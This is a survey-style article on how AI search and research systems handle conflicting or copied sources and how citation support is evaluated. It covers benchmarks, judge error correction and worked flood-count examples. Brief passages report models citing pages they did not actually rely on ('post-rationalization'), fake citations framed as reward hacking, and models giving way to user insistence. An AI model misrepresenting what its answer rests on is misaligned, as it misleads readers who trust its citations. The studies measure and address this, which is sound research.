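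In two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four out of five runs, and instructing it to group the papers by trial fixed this. These are very few cases, but they suggest storing an origin next to each claim in the source registry and grouping the claims by origin in the prompt. Clues to the origin include phrases like "according to the council", identical quotations and unusually specific figures that match.

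### A test for duplicated evidence and overlooked conflict

In October 2026, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, brought independence and conflict together in one test. A judge receives the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations, and makes up to six checks in order:

1. The main claim cites a page that exists and is on the subject.
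2. At least two cited pages support the claim.
3. Their support comes from at least two separate origins, which the paper calls evidence roots.
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If the pages agree, the answer doesn't exaggerate or weaken what they say. If they conflict, the answer names which page takes which position.
6. If they conflict, the answer weighs them sensibly by authority, date and consistency.

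The label is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. A repost or paraphrase has the same evidence root as its original, and two articles based on the same press release also share a root. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as separate roots, even if they concern the same event.

Zhao and colleagues first applied the checks to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed an automatic correctness test, but 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that drew on the same original source, and 32 (12.5%) ignored a conflict between sources.

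The share with one root isn't an error rate, because some facts have only one possible origin. For example, only the council knows how many people it ordered to leave. The 12.5% figure understates how often the assistant overlooks conflict, because judging stops at the first failure and 112 answers never reached the fourth check. Of the 144 that did, about 54 had conflicting pages, and the assistant ignored the conflict in roughly six out of ten of those.

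Real answers rarely reached the last checks, so the researchers built a more balanced test set. They kept real questions and retrieved pages, added invented pages where they needed a copied or conflicting page, and rewrote each answer to fail at a chosen check. To keep judges from spotting the invented pages by their format, they matched the style of the surrounding pages and added the same number to every set. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the intended result for 1,718 of 1,856 examples. After two more models judged these, human experts removed 332 whose verdicts they disagreed with and 226 that were too easy, leaving 1,160.

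Open models without special training gave exactly the right label for 22% to 87% of the examples. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 42%. The paper gives results for each check only for models the researchers trained on this task. The two best scored 0.89 and 0.90 out of 1 for recognising shared roots, and 0.85 and 0.86 for conflict. These scores penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so other systems could have quite different rates.

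The instructions for the fourth check also define conflict more loosely than CONFLICTS does. They include key numbers that "differ significantly across sources" but exclude complementary information, so a judge could decide either way on whether the newspaper's 1,200 and the council's 1,640 conflict. Some of the conflicts that Yuanbao ignored may have been differences of date or definition, for which a clear answer with the right date would have been enough.

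## What to tell the reader when sources disagree

A writer who knows why two figures differ still has to decide what to tell the reader. The writer can pick one source and explain the choice, report each position with its source, give a range, or say that the question is unsettled. Each option suits some disagreements but misleads the reader in others.

### Four ways to report a disagreement

Suppose the flood search also finds page D, where the fire service gives its own count of people who left under an order, covering the same dates as the council's count. The right form for the answer then depends on the question and the fire service's number.

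| Form of answer | When it is right | Flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one source and say why | The other figures are out of date, wrong or about something else | 1,640 left; the figure of 1,200 covers only the first day |
| Report both, each with its source | The sources are incompatible and nothing shows which is right | Page D has 900: the council counted 1,640 and the fire service 900 |
| Give a range | The sources estimate the same quantity and differ a little | Page D has 1,710: between 1,640 and 1,710 left, on two counts |
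| Say it is unsettled | The evidence can't decide the question | Would more people have left if the order had come earlier? The pages contain opinions but no evidence |

A writer that picks one source should give a reason the reader can check, such as "the council's report is later and covers the whole flood", rather than just calling that source "the most reliable".

A range can mislead the reader if its ends measure different things, even though it looks careful. "Between 1,200 and 2,150 people left" has a source for each end, but 1,200 is one evening's count, 2,150 is the number of orders, and nobody estimated anything in between. Even a proper range covers only the sources that the system found. It isn't a margin of error, so the true number can lie outside it, for example if the council and the fire service both missed the same street.

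A writer can also claim too much by calling a question unsettled. After reading three pages, a writer can say that those pages don't give a total, but they seldom support "Nobody knows how many people left", because that is a claim about all the evidence.

### Good and bad answers about the flood

With only pages A, B and C, a good answer to "How many people left?" would be:

> The council reported a month after the flood that 1,640 of the 2,150 people ordered to leave had done so (P102). A newspaper's figure of about 1,200 covers only those who had left by the first nightfall (P101).

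The first sentence answers the question and makes clear that the count covers only people under an order. The second explains a number the reader may well come across elsewhere. The answer omits the blog because its author copied the newspaper.

| Bad answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Sources disagree. A newspaper and a blog report that about 1,200 people left (P101, P103), while the council reports 1,640 (P102)." | False balance: a first-night figure and a total appear as rival estimates, and a copy counts as a second source |
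| "About 1,200 people left (P101, P103)." | False certainty: the reader never learns of the later and higher count |
| "Between 1,200 and 2,150 people left (P101, P102)." | A range made from two different quantities |

A program that only looked for the numbers on the cited pages would accept all three.

An answer shows false balance when it gives a position more standing than the evidence supports, and false certainty when it leaves out a disagreement or exception that matters. It can avoid one of these errors and still make the other. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated. It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions, such as severe allergies. Saying that experts are divided on vaccination would have been worse, because that is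 false balance. A good answer would give the general recommendation and then the exceptions, citing a source for each.

### What models do without help

Cattan and colleagues measured how often models answer the queries in CONFLICTS in a suitable form. Five models wrote answers with citations, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. A judge model decided whether the form of each answer suited the query's category, such as a neutral account of each view for a contested question. The judge's verdict matched the human one on 89% of a sample of 100 answers.

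With an ordinary prompt, the models answered in a suitable form for 59–68% of the queries. When the researchers told them the correct category, the figure rose to 88–91%, an average gain of 24 points. The models included the correct fact about as often as before, so knowing the category mostly changed how they presented it. Some gain was to be expected, because the judge marked each answer against the same category that the model had received.

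In practice nobody can supply the correct category, so the researchers also had the models name it themselves before answering. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, which did best with the ordinary prompt.

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Model receives the correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
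| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Naming the category helped only on contested questions. On plain facts, the model did slightly worse, perhaps because looking for a conflict sometimes led it to report one that didn't exist.

The researchers also read 40 of this model's unsuitable answers. It gave one view or leaned heavily towards one on contested questions, but often hedged on plain facts and outdated figures. Asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave 258 and added that other sources had over 260, as though the sources disagreed. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower numbers as older. A general instruction to hedge more would therefore help on contested questions but worsen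 the unnecessary hedging on plain facts.

General instructions also did little in a test of longer texts. Liu and colleagues gave models pages from both sides of 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims had at least one page supporting them and one contradicting them. A short instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share to 50.4%, and detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

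These percentages probably make the reports look worse than they are. If a model writes a balanced sentence such as "the council reports one thing and residents another", the scoring can treat each half as a separate claim that ignores the other side. Detailed rules about naming sources encourage such sentences, which may explain why the rules didn't help.

Telling a model about a specific conflict worked better than giving it a general instruction to weigh the evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. A model answered from ten search results, checked its answer for conflicts with those results, then answered again after being shown the conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with only the general instruction. Among the 221 questions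 where the check found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones. In one of those 5 cases, the model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal, but it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages were wrong.

### Which evidence models prefer

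When a model picks one source over another, it may not use the criteria a careful person would. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested the models of the time on real web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models considerably more than its style, including features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references. Adding a single line to the top of a page, stating that the text was about the question, made models side with that page substantially more often.

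More recent models do respond to the kind of source, at least when it is stated explicitly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two conflicting pieces of information, each attributed to a different source. Every model had a consistent order of preference, and overall they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred popular sources. Most slightly preferred people with academic titles, women and older people.

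The two results are compatible, because the 2024 experiment changed the text of the page and the 2026 one changed the name attached to the information. A model may overlook signs of credibility scattered through a long page and still use a clear label. This is a reason to store the type of source in the registry and put it next to each snippet. A label can't replace judgment, though. A preference for governments gives the right result for the number of people who left the flooded town, but it would be a poor guide to whether the council gave the order too late, since the council has an interest in the answer.

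### Letting the pages argue

Most systems put all the evidence into one prompt and leave the model to sort it out. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested an alternative called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate:

1. Each retrieved page goes to a separate agent, which answers the question from that page alone.
2. Another model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
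3. Each agent sees the combined answer and can keep or revise its own.
4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Their example question is when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives a false date, 1998. A good answer includes the first two dates, says whose they are, and leaves out the third. Each agent starts with a single page, so the only page about the professor can't be overlooked among several about the player.

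To test this mixture of problems, the researchers built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 correct answers each. Each question comes with about 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. A response counts as right only if it includes every correct answer and no false ones. The researchers also used two older tests that each cover one part of the problem. In the table, the first number is the percentage right with all the pages in one prompt, and the second is the percentage right after a debate.

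| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval (one right answer, some false text) | 27.3 → 43.1 | 38.5 → 57.7 | 21.0 → 38.5 |
| AmbigDocs (several right answers) | 54.2 → 58.2 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 51.5 → 63.0 |
| RAMDocs (both, plus irrelevant text) | 32.6 → 34.4 | 20.6 → 26.4 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped every time, but least on RAMDocs, where the problems occur together as they do on the web. There, it helped Llama answer nine more of the 500 questions correctly. Debate also requires many calls. With 5.5 pages and three rounds, it can take about 17 agent calls, plus the aggregator's.

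The comparison included Astute RAG, a method that groups the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge and answers from the most reliable group. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the single prompt on FaithEval, 34.0 to 21.0. But a method designed to pick one answer will do badly when several are right, as on AmbigDocs, where Astute RAG scored 15.0 against the single prompt's 51.5.

When Wang and colleagues increased the number of false pages per question from one to three, the scores of the other two methods fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest. Giving each page its own agent doesn't solve the problem of copied sources, since pages A and C would each get an agent arguing for 1,200. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may start from much higher scores.

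### Choosing between claims before writing

In *ArbGraph*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the same name that removes the losing claims before they reach the writer. A model splits the retrieved pages into single claims. The program then merges claims that mean the same thing and discards those unrelated to the question. Another step marks pairs that support or contradict each other. Each claim has a credibility score between 0 and 1.

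In each round, the program selects the three most important contradictions, those where both claims have high and similar credibility. A model reads each pair, along with the claims that support each side, and picks a winner or declines to decide. A win adds 0.8 to the claim's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its credibility, and a loss subtracts 0.8. If two claims start at 0.5, one verdict moves them to 0.69 and 0.31. Claims below 0.3 don't reach the writer, so the loser is kept after the first verdict, but a second loss lowers it to 0.17 and removes it.

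With Qwen3-4B, a small model, reports written this way covered 83.3% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 79.2% for the best competing method and 63.5% for a standard setup. On a second test, 33.3% of their claims were unsupported or incorrect, compared with 36.9% for the best competing method and 51.4% for the standard setup. Both tests assess long answers in general and don't specifically measure how a method handles conflicting sources. The most direct evidence on that is a manual check of 50 decisions between claims, which found 96% of them correct.

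In one of the paper's examples, the question is how the United States is related to the East Asia Summit, a regional forum. According to the retrieved pages, the country joined in 2011 and its president skipped the 2017 meeting. A standard system concluded that the United States wasn't a member. ArbGraph distinguished membership from attendance and gave the right answer.

This example works because the apparent conflict disappeared on inspection. If the claims had lost the words that explain the difference, the method could have removed a true one. "About 1,200 people left" and "1,640 people left" look like a contradiction, and the method deletes whichever claim loses twice, so the writer can't explain the difference. On a contested question, the method can delete one side of the debate. Niu and colleagues designed it for factual errors, and a system should probably use it only after deciding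 that a disagreement has one right answer.

### Carrying the disagreement forward

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, keep the disagreement as a number that determines what kind of answer the writer gives. A small model scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. If there are M candidates and a passage's scores add up to E, then

belief in a candidate = its score / (E + M)

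ignorance = M / (E + M)

An irrelevant passage scores zero for everything, so it contributes only ignorance. The program combines the passages one at a time. When two passages support different candidates, it multiplies the opposing beliefs to get the amount of conflict, then adds 60% of that conflict to the overall uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below 0.35, the writer answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree, and at 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer.

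Suppose the candidates are 1,200 and 1,640, and pages A and B each score 8 for their own figure. Each page then has a belief of 8/10 = 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the uncertainty is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

The writer would therefore report a disagreement. If the program now adds page C, the blog, also with a score of 8 for 1,200, the uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the writer answers "1,200" without mentioning the council. If the blog comes before the council's report, the uncertainty ends at 0.47 and the writer reports a disagreement. So a copied page can hide a conflict, and the result can depend on the order of the pages. The method also treats any two sufficiently different numbers as incompatible, so it would count a first-night figure and a total as a conflict unless an earlier step had separated them.

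The paper compares its system with Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved text, on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence. At least one statement was unsupported or contradicted in 34.8% of the new system's answers, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG. The new system's answers explained 51.2% of real conflicts, compared with 35.2%. But it also declined to answer more often, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1%, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

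Abstention doesn't seem to account for all of the gain. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, Hossain and colleagues' system declined to answer 28.4% of the time and made unsupported statements in 32.1% of answers, both lower than with the default settings. It explained slightly fewer conflicts (48.4%). A developer who cares most about useful answers might prefer these thresholds.

### When the model's memory disagrees

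A page can also contradict what the model learnt in training. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses only this kind of conflict. Its method, TCR, gives the model three extra signals: whether the retrieved text is on the subject of the question, whether it seems factually consistent, and how well the model could answer from memory. Text that is on the subject but factually inconsistent suggests a conflict. The third signal strongly affects whether the model keeps its own answer. The model replaced its answer with the page's about 42% of the time when this signal was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

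On ordinary search questions with a single web page as context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 54.8% with TCR and 51.2% with Astute RAG. The evidence that TCR protects models from misleading text is much weaker. According to the abstract, TCR cut the rate at which such text overrode a correct answer by 29.3 points. But in the paper's results table, the corresponding measure, for which lower should be better, rises from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama 3 8B on one of the two test sets, and it rises in every other comparison too. The table as printed contradicts the abstract, though the column may be mislabeled.

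For a research system that cites its sources, trusting the model's confident memory over a page is questionable in principle, because the memory can be out of date and there is no page to cite for it. It would be better to treat the memory as a reason to search again. If the new search finds nothing, the answer should follow the original page and attribute the statement to it.

### When the contrary evidence arrives late

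A research agent often forms an answer early and finds the page that contradicts it later. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested four open models in a similar position. They collected wrong answers that each model had given from memory, put them back into the conversation as earlier answers, and supplied passages that contained the correct answers. The conflict was therefore between a source and the model's own mistake, not between two sources.

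| Model | Correct with no earlier answer | Change when the model had stated the wrong answer confidently | Change when the user insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | about 94% | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | about 96% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the four models corrected themselves almost as well as if they had never made the mistake. Nemotron often repeated it, even when given the right answer. When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost accuracy mainly because it declined to answer, and it agreed with the user less often. That condition changed both the speaker and the wording and also asked the model to confirm the answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

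Searching added other ways to fail. In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the right answer at the top of the first search results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage into the context, Qwen3.5 almost always answered correctly, but in 19 of 51 runs Nemotron kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and gave no answer.

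These results suggest two precautions for a system that uses a weaker model to compare sources. The program can give the model the old and new passages without the earlier draft, so that nothing in the prompt indicates which passage the model chose before. The program can also open any page that appears to contradict the draft, instead of letting the agent decide whether to open it.

### Whether to resolve a disagreement or show it

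One argument for resolving disagreements is that the system is better placed to do it than the reader. Somebody who asks how many people left hasn't read the pages and may not know whether a newspaper or a council is the better source. The system has both pages, their dates and the words around each figure. If it only lists the figures, the reader has to choose between them without that information. Many differences between search results can also be resolved. Three quarters of the queries in CONFLICTS involved plain facts, outdated pages, misinformation or answers that fit together, although the researchers didn't choose the queries to be typical. If a system reports such differences as disputes, readers will learn to ignore its warnings about real ones.

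The case for showing disagreements between sources is that models choose badly between them in ways the reader can't see. They can favour a page because it matches the question, because the source is popular, or because several other pages repeat it, and none of this makes a figure true. When the choice is wrong, the citation still leads to a page that supports the claim, so a reader who checks it won't discover the mistake without seeing the figure that the system left out. Mentioning a disagreement unnecessarily takes up a few seconds of the reader's time, but omitting one can put a wrong figure in somebody's own report.

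The second argument seems stronger when the model has only an overall impression to go on, and the first when the records contain a specific reason for the choice. A developer could therefore let the writer settle a disagreement only if it can name a later date, a different quantity or group, a copied source or a demonstrable error. Otherwise the answer would give both positions with their sources. Even when the writer settles a disagreement, it should mention the rejected figure if the reader is likely to see it elsewhere, as the good answer about the flood does with 1,200. A long report can't do this for every small discrepancy, but the program can store the rejected claims with the reasons for rejecting them, and show them to a reader who asks.

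## Testing whether a citation supports its claim, and whether the model relied on it

An answer can attribute each side of a disagreement to the right source and still contain sentences that the cited pages don't support. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimate that a person can check only about 15 claims an hour, so checking a report with 100 claims would take most of a working day. Researchers therefore usually use a language model to judge whether the cited pages support each claim.

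### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims that a judge can check one at a time. Fill in whatever each claim refers to, so that "1,640 did" becomes "1,640 of the 2,150 people ordered to leave did so".
2. Decide which claims need a citation. Leave out headings, advice and remarks about the answer itself, but keep every factual claim, including those without a citation.
3. Pair each claim with its citations.
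4. Get the text of each cited page from the source registry, as the system originally read it.
5. Ask the judge whether that text supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.

How a program splits the answer affects the score. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the benchmark from which most later tests take their measures. ALCE splits answers into sentences, so a sentence with three facts fails if one of them lacks support. Checked as separate claims, the same facts would give two passes and one failure.

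Smaller claims give more detail, but a model has to split the text into them and can lose some. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, compared its claim checker with two law-trained annotators on 148 claims. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators thought needed attention. The annotators saw only claims that the system had extracted, so this figure excludes any claims lost in splitting.

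For step 2, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, sorts claims into six types. Some claims have their own citation, some have support elsewhere in the report, and others are structural or impossible to verify. Claims with no identifiable support either have their own type or share one with these. They have to stay in the count because the test is meant to find them.

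A judge needs the source text to tell whether a citation supports its claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three models rated how verifiable answers about rare diseases were, but they didn't have the cited sources. They rated how well referenced an answer looked, and they agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict.

The judge also needs clear rules. In their clinical test, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to treat the quotation as the only evidence and to ignore its own medical knowledge. The judge could use the question to work out which patients a claim was about, but not as evidence for the claim. If the quotation contradicted any part of a claim, the whole claim counted as contradicted. If two verdicts fit equally well, the judge had to choose the one that gave the claim less credit.

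### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues defined the two usual measures, which for claims are

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that help to support their claim / all citations

For recall, the ALCE judge checks each claim against all of its citations together. A claim scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the combined text supports it, and 0 otherwise.

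For precision, a citation scores 1 if the cited pages together support the claim and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it. A second page that fully supports the claim therefore also scores 1, even though the reader could do without it. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

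Suppose an answer has 10 claims that need support and 12 citations:

| Claims | Number | Citations | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Cited but not fully supported | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uncited | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Citation recall is 6/10 = 60%, and citation precision is 9/12 = 75%.

Some tests check only claims that have a citation. Here that would give 6/8 = 75%, which matches the precision only by coincidence, and it would leave out the two uncited claims. A system could also improve this score by citing less. If it dropped the citations from the two claims that failed, the score would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% because no more claims would be supported than before.

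### Choices that change the score

Two careful testers can get very different recall from the same answer. Suppose that in the example:

- the cited pages support part of each of the two claims that failed
- the two uncited claims continue a point from an earlier sentence, and the page cited there supports them
- two of the six supported claims cite pages that are now behind a paywall.

| Rule | Recall |
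|---|---|
| Only full support counts, and the judge reads the stored pages | 6/10 = 60% |
| Partial support earns half a point | 7/10 = 70% |
| Partial support counts as support | 8/10 = 80% |
| Claims can inherit citations from earlier sentences | 8/10 = 80% |
| Pages behind a paywall count as unsupportive | 4/10 = 40% |
| The test leaves out claims whose pages are behind a paywall | 4/8 = 50% |

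Accepting both partial support and inherited citations would give 100%.

Testers disagree about how serious **partial support** is. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), on citations in scientific papers, treats it as a minor error, for example when a claim is broader than the evidence. GANDR counts partially supported claims among those that need attention. "2,150 people left" shares most of its words with the council's sentence but is wrong about what the user asked. A test should therefore report partial support separately before turning it into points.

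A sentence with several citations may need more than one of them for full support. Together, the two pages cited in "About 1,200 people had left by the first nightfall, and 1,640 left in all (P101, P102)" support every word, but each fails if the judge reads it alone. Judging the pages together is fairer for recall, but it complicates precision. Suppose the sentence also cites the blog, P103, and the blogger copied the words "by the first nightfall" along with the number. Neither the newspaper nor the blog supports the whole sentence alone, and if either is removed, the remaining citations still support it. The ALCE rule then marks both as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks citations that support part of a statement. Splitting the sentence into two claims avoids the problem.

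**Citations in neighbouring sentences.** DEER has a model find the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, then adds their citations to the claim's own. A test can also apply a citation at the end of a paragraph to the sentences before it. Both rules reflect how people write, but they give the judge more text that might support the claim by chance, so a test should report citation recall with and without the citations taken from other sentences.

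Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that giving the judge only the start of each passage makes the unsupported rate several times higher. Their judge reads long passages in overlapping sections so it can find support anywhere in them. If a page has changed since the system read it, the stored text shows whether the citation was correct, while the current page shows whether a reader can confirm the claim today.

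Checking that a page loads doesn't reliably detect a paywall. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) pass any link for which the server returns the standard success code. A page with one free paragraph and a subscription form can also return that code, and the judge will then look for the claim in the free paragraph. If there is no stored text, "could not check" is a more accurate verdict than "unsupported".

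### How often judges are wrong

Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A single agreement figure can be high even for a judge that accepts every claim, if nearly all the claims in the sample are supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a judge of whether references exist. The judge's verdicts matched human labels for 96% of 50 citations, but the test could not distinguish it from a judge that calls every reference real.

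ALCE checked citations with an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples. Even after training for the task, GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% on a score that averages performance on supported and unsupported examples.

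They also examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In over 66%, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% occurred because the people who wrote the labels had seen the whole web page, while the model had only an extract. The models are long out of date, but a stronger model given the same extracts would still make the second kind of mistake.

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges from 2025 and 2026 on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, and the researchers had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Six models proposed the correct labels, and a person reviewed them all. The judges were much more likely to reject a good citation than to accept a planted error. They rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported, and between 86% and nearly 100% of the claims with planted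 errors, depending on the kind of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between any of the eight on this task. However, only about 115 of the pairs were supported, which is too few to rank the judges with confidence.

Goo and colleagues compared five judges on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
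|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The judges differ mainly in how much evidence they require to mark a claim as supported. The three that give a score as well as a verdict were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones.

On the same AI-written answers, the most lenient judge flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, while the strictest flagged between 14% and 18%. The judges also flagged different citations, with one accepting 60% to 80% of those that another had flagged. A published rate therefore means little unless it comes with the name of the judge and the rules it followed.

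Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise to strict judges rejecting good citations. That is probably right, but the sensitivities in the table can't hold for these answers. With a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.97, DeBERTa-NLI could accept at most a quarter of any set of citations, yet it accepted more than 80% of these. The claims in the answers must have been much easier for it to recognise as supported. Using the table's error rates to correct the results would therefore produce meaningless figures.

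### Correcting the rate for judge error

If the error rates do fit the answers, a simple formula corrects the result. The judge accepts some supported claims correctly and some unsupported claims by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

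Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 60% of the claims. The corrected rate is

(0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7 = 57%

If 57 of 100 claims are supported, the judge accepts about 51 of those and wrongly accepts about 9 of the other 43, so it accepts about 60 in total.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. They show that uncorrected results make poor systems look better and good systems look worse. This judge overstates support when the true rate is below 67% and understates it when the rate is above 67%. A system with 30% support would appear to have 41%, and one with 90% would appear to have 83%. The judge also shrinks every difference between systems to 70% of its true size.

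Sensitivity and specificity have to come from claims that people have labelled, and small samples leave both uncertain. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the margin of error. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate over n claims, t is the corrected rate, s₁ is sensitivity measured on m₁ supported claims, and s₀ is specificity measured on m₀ unsupported ones. With 1,000 claims to test and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 49% to 65%. Without the correction, the tester would have reported 60% with a margin of 3 points, which looks more precise but leaves out most of the uncertainty.

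The correction works badly if the judge is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When that number is barely above zero, a small error in either rate greatly changes the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the number as a warning.

Using one set of labelled claims to correct the judge's results for several systems can also rank those systems in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of system X's claims are supported and 75% of system Y's are. The judge's specificity is 0.8 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for Y and only 0.8 for X, because X writes long sentences. The judge then accepts 68% of X's claims and 72.5% of Y's. Correcting both with the rates measured on Y gives 69% for X and 75% for Y. The correction widens Y's apparent lead from 4.5 points to about 6, although X is actually 5 points better.

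Fiedler found such a reversal when two models graded answers to exam questions. On Fiedler's measure, one judge scored 0.38 for one system's biology answers and 0.09 for the other's. Anyone comparing two research systems should therefore have people label some claims from each.

To find individual bad citations, a developer can use labelled claims to set a threshold on the judge's score. Goo and colleagues take n citations that people have marked as unsupported and sort them by score, lowest first. To catch at least 90% of bad citations on average, the program flags every new citation that scores no higher than the kth citation in the list, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 labelled citations, k is 90.

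This works only if the labelled citations resemble the ones the system will get wrong. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using random passages from the right paper, it caught only 37% of citations to passages that were on the subject but didn't support the claim. Such citations are harder to spot than random ones, and they are the kind of mistake research systems make.

### The planting experiment and the 57% figure

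Even a perfect judge of whether a page supports a claim can't show whether the model relied on that page. For example, a model may name the capital of Germany from memory and then cite a page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this post-rationalization. Such a citation can be correct without being faithful, because the model didn't use the page to reach its answer.

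The paper's experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches whose answers are in Wikipedia.

1. The model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
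3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the doctored passage for that phrase.

They reasoned that a stray phrase with no context isn't evidence, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* later repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted phrase. The figures for Qwen are the results with the planted phrase minus the results of the control run.

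| Passage with the planted phrase | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B, same question set |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 10.8% |
| Retrieved but not cited before | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

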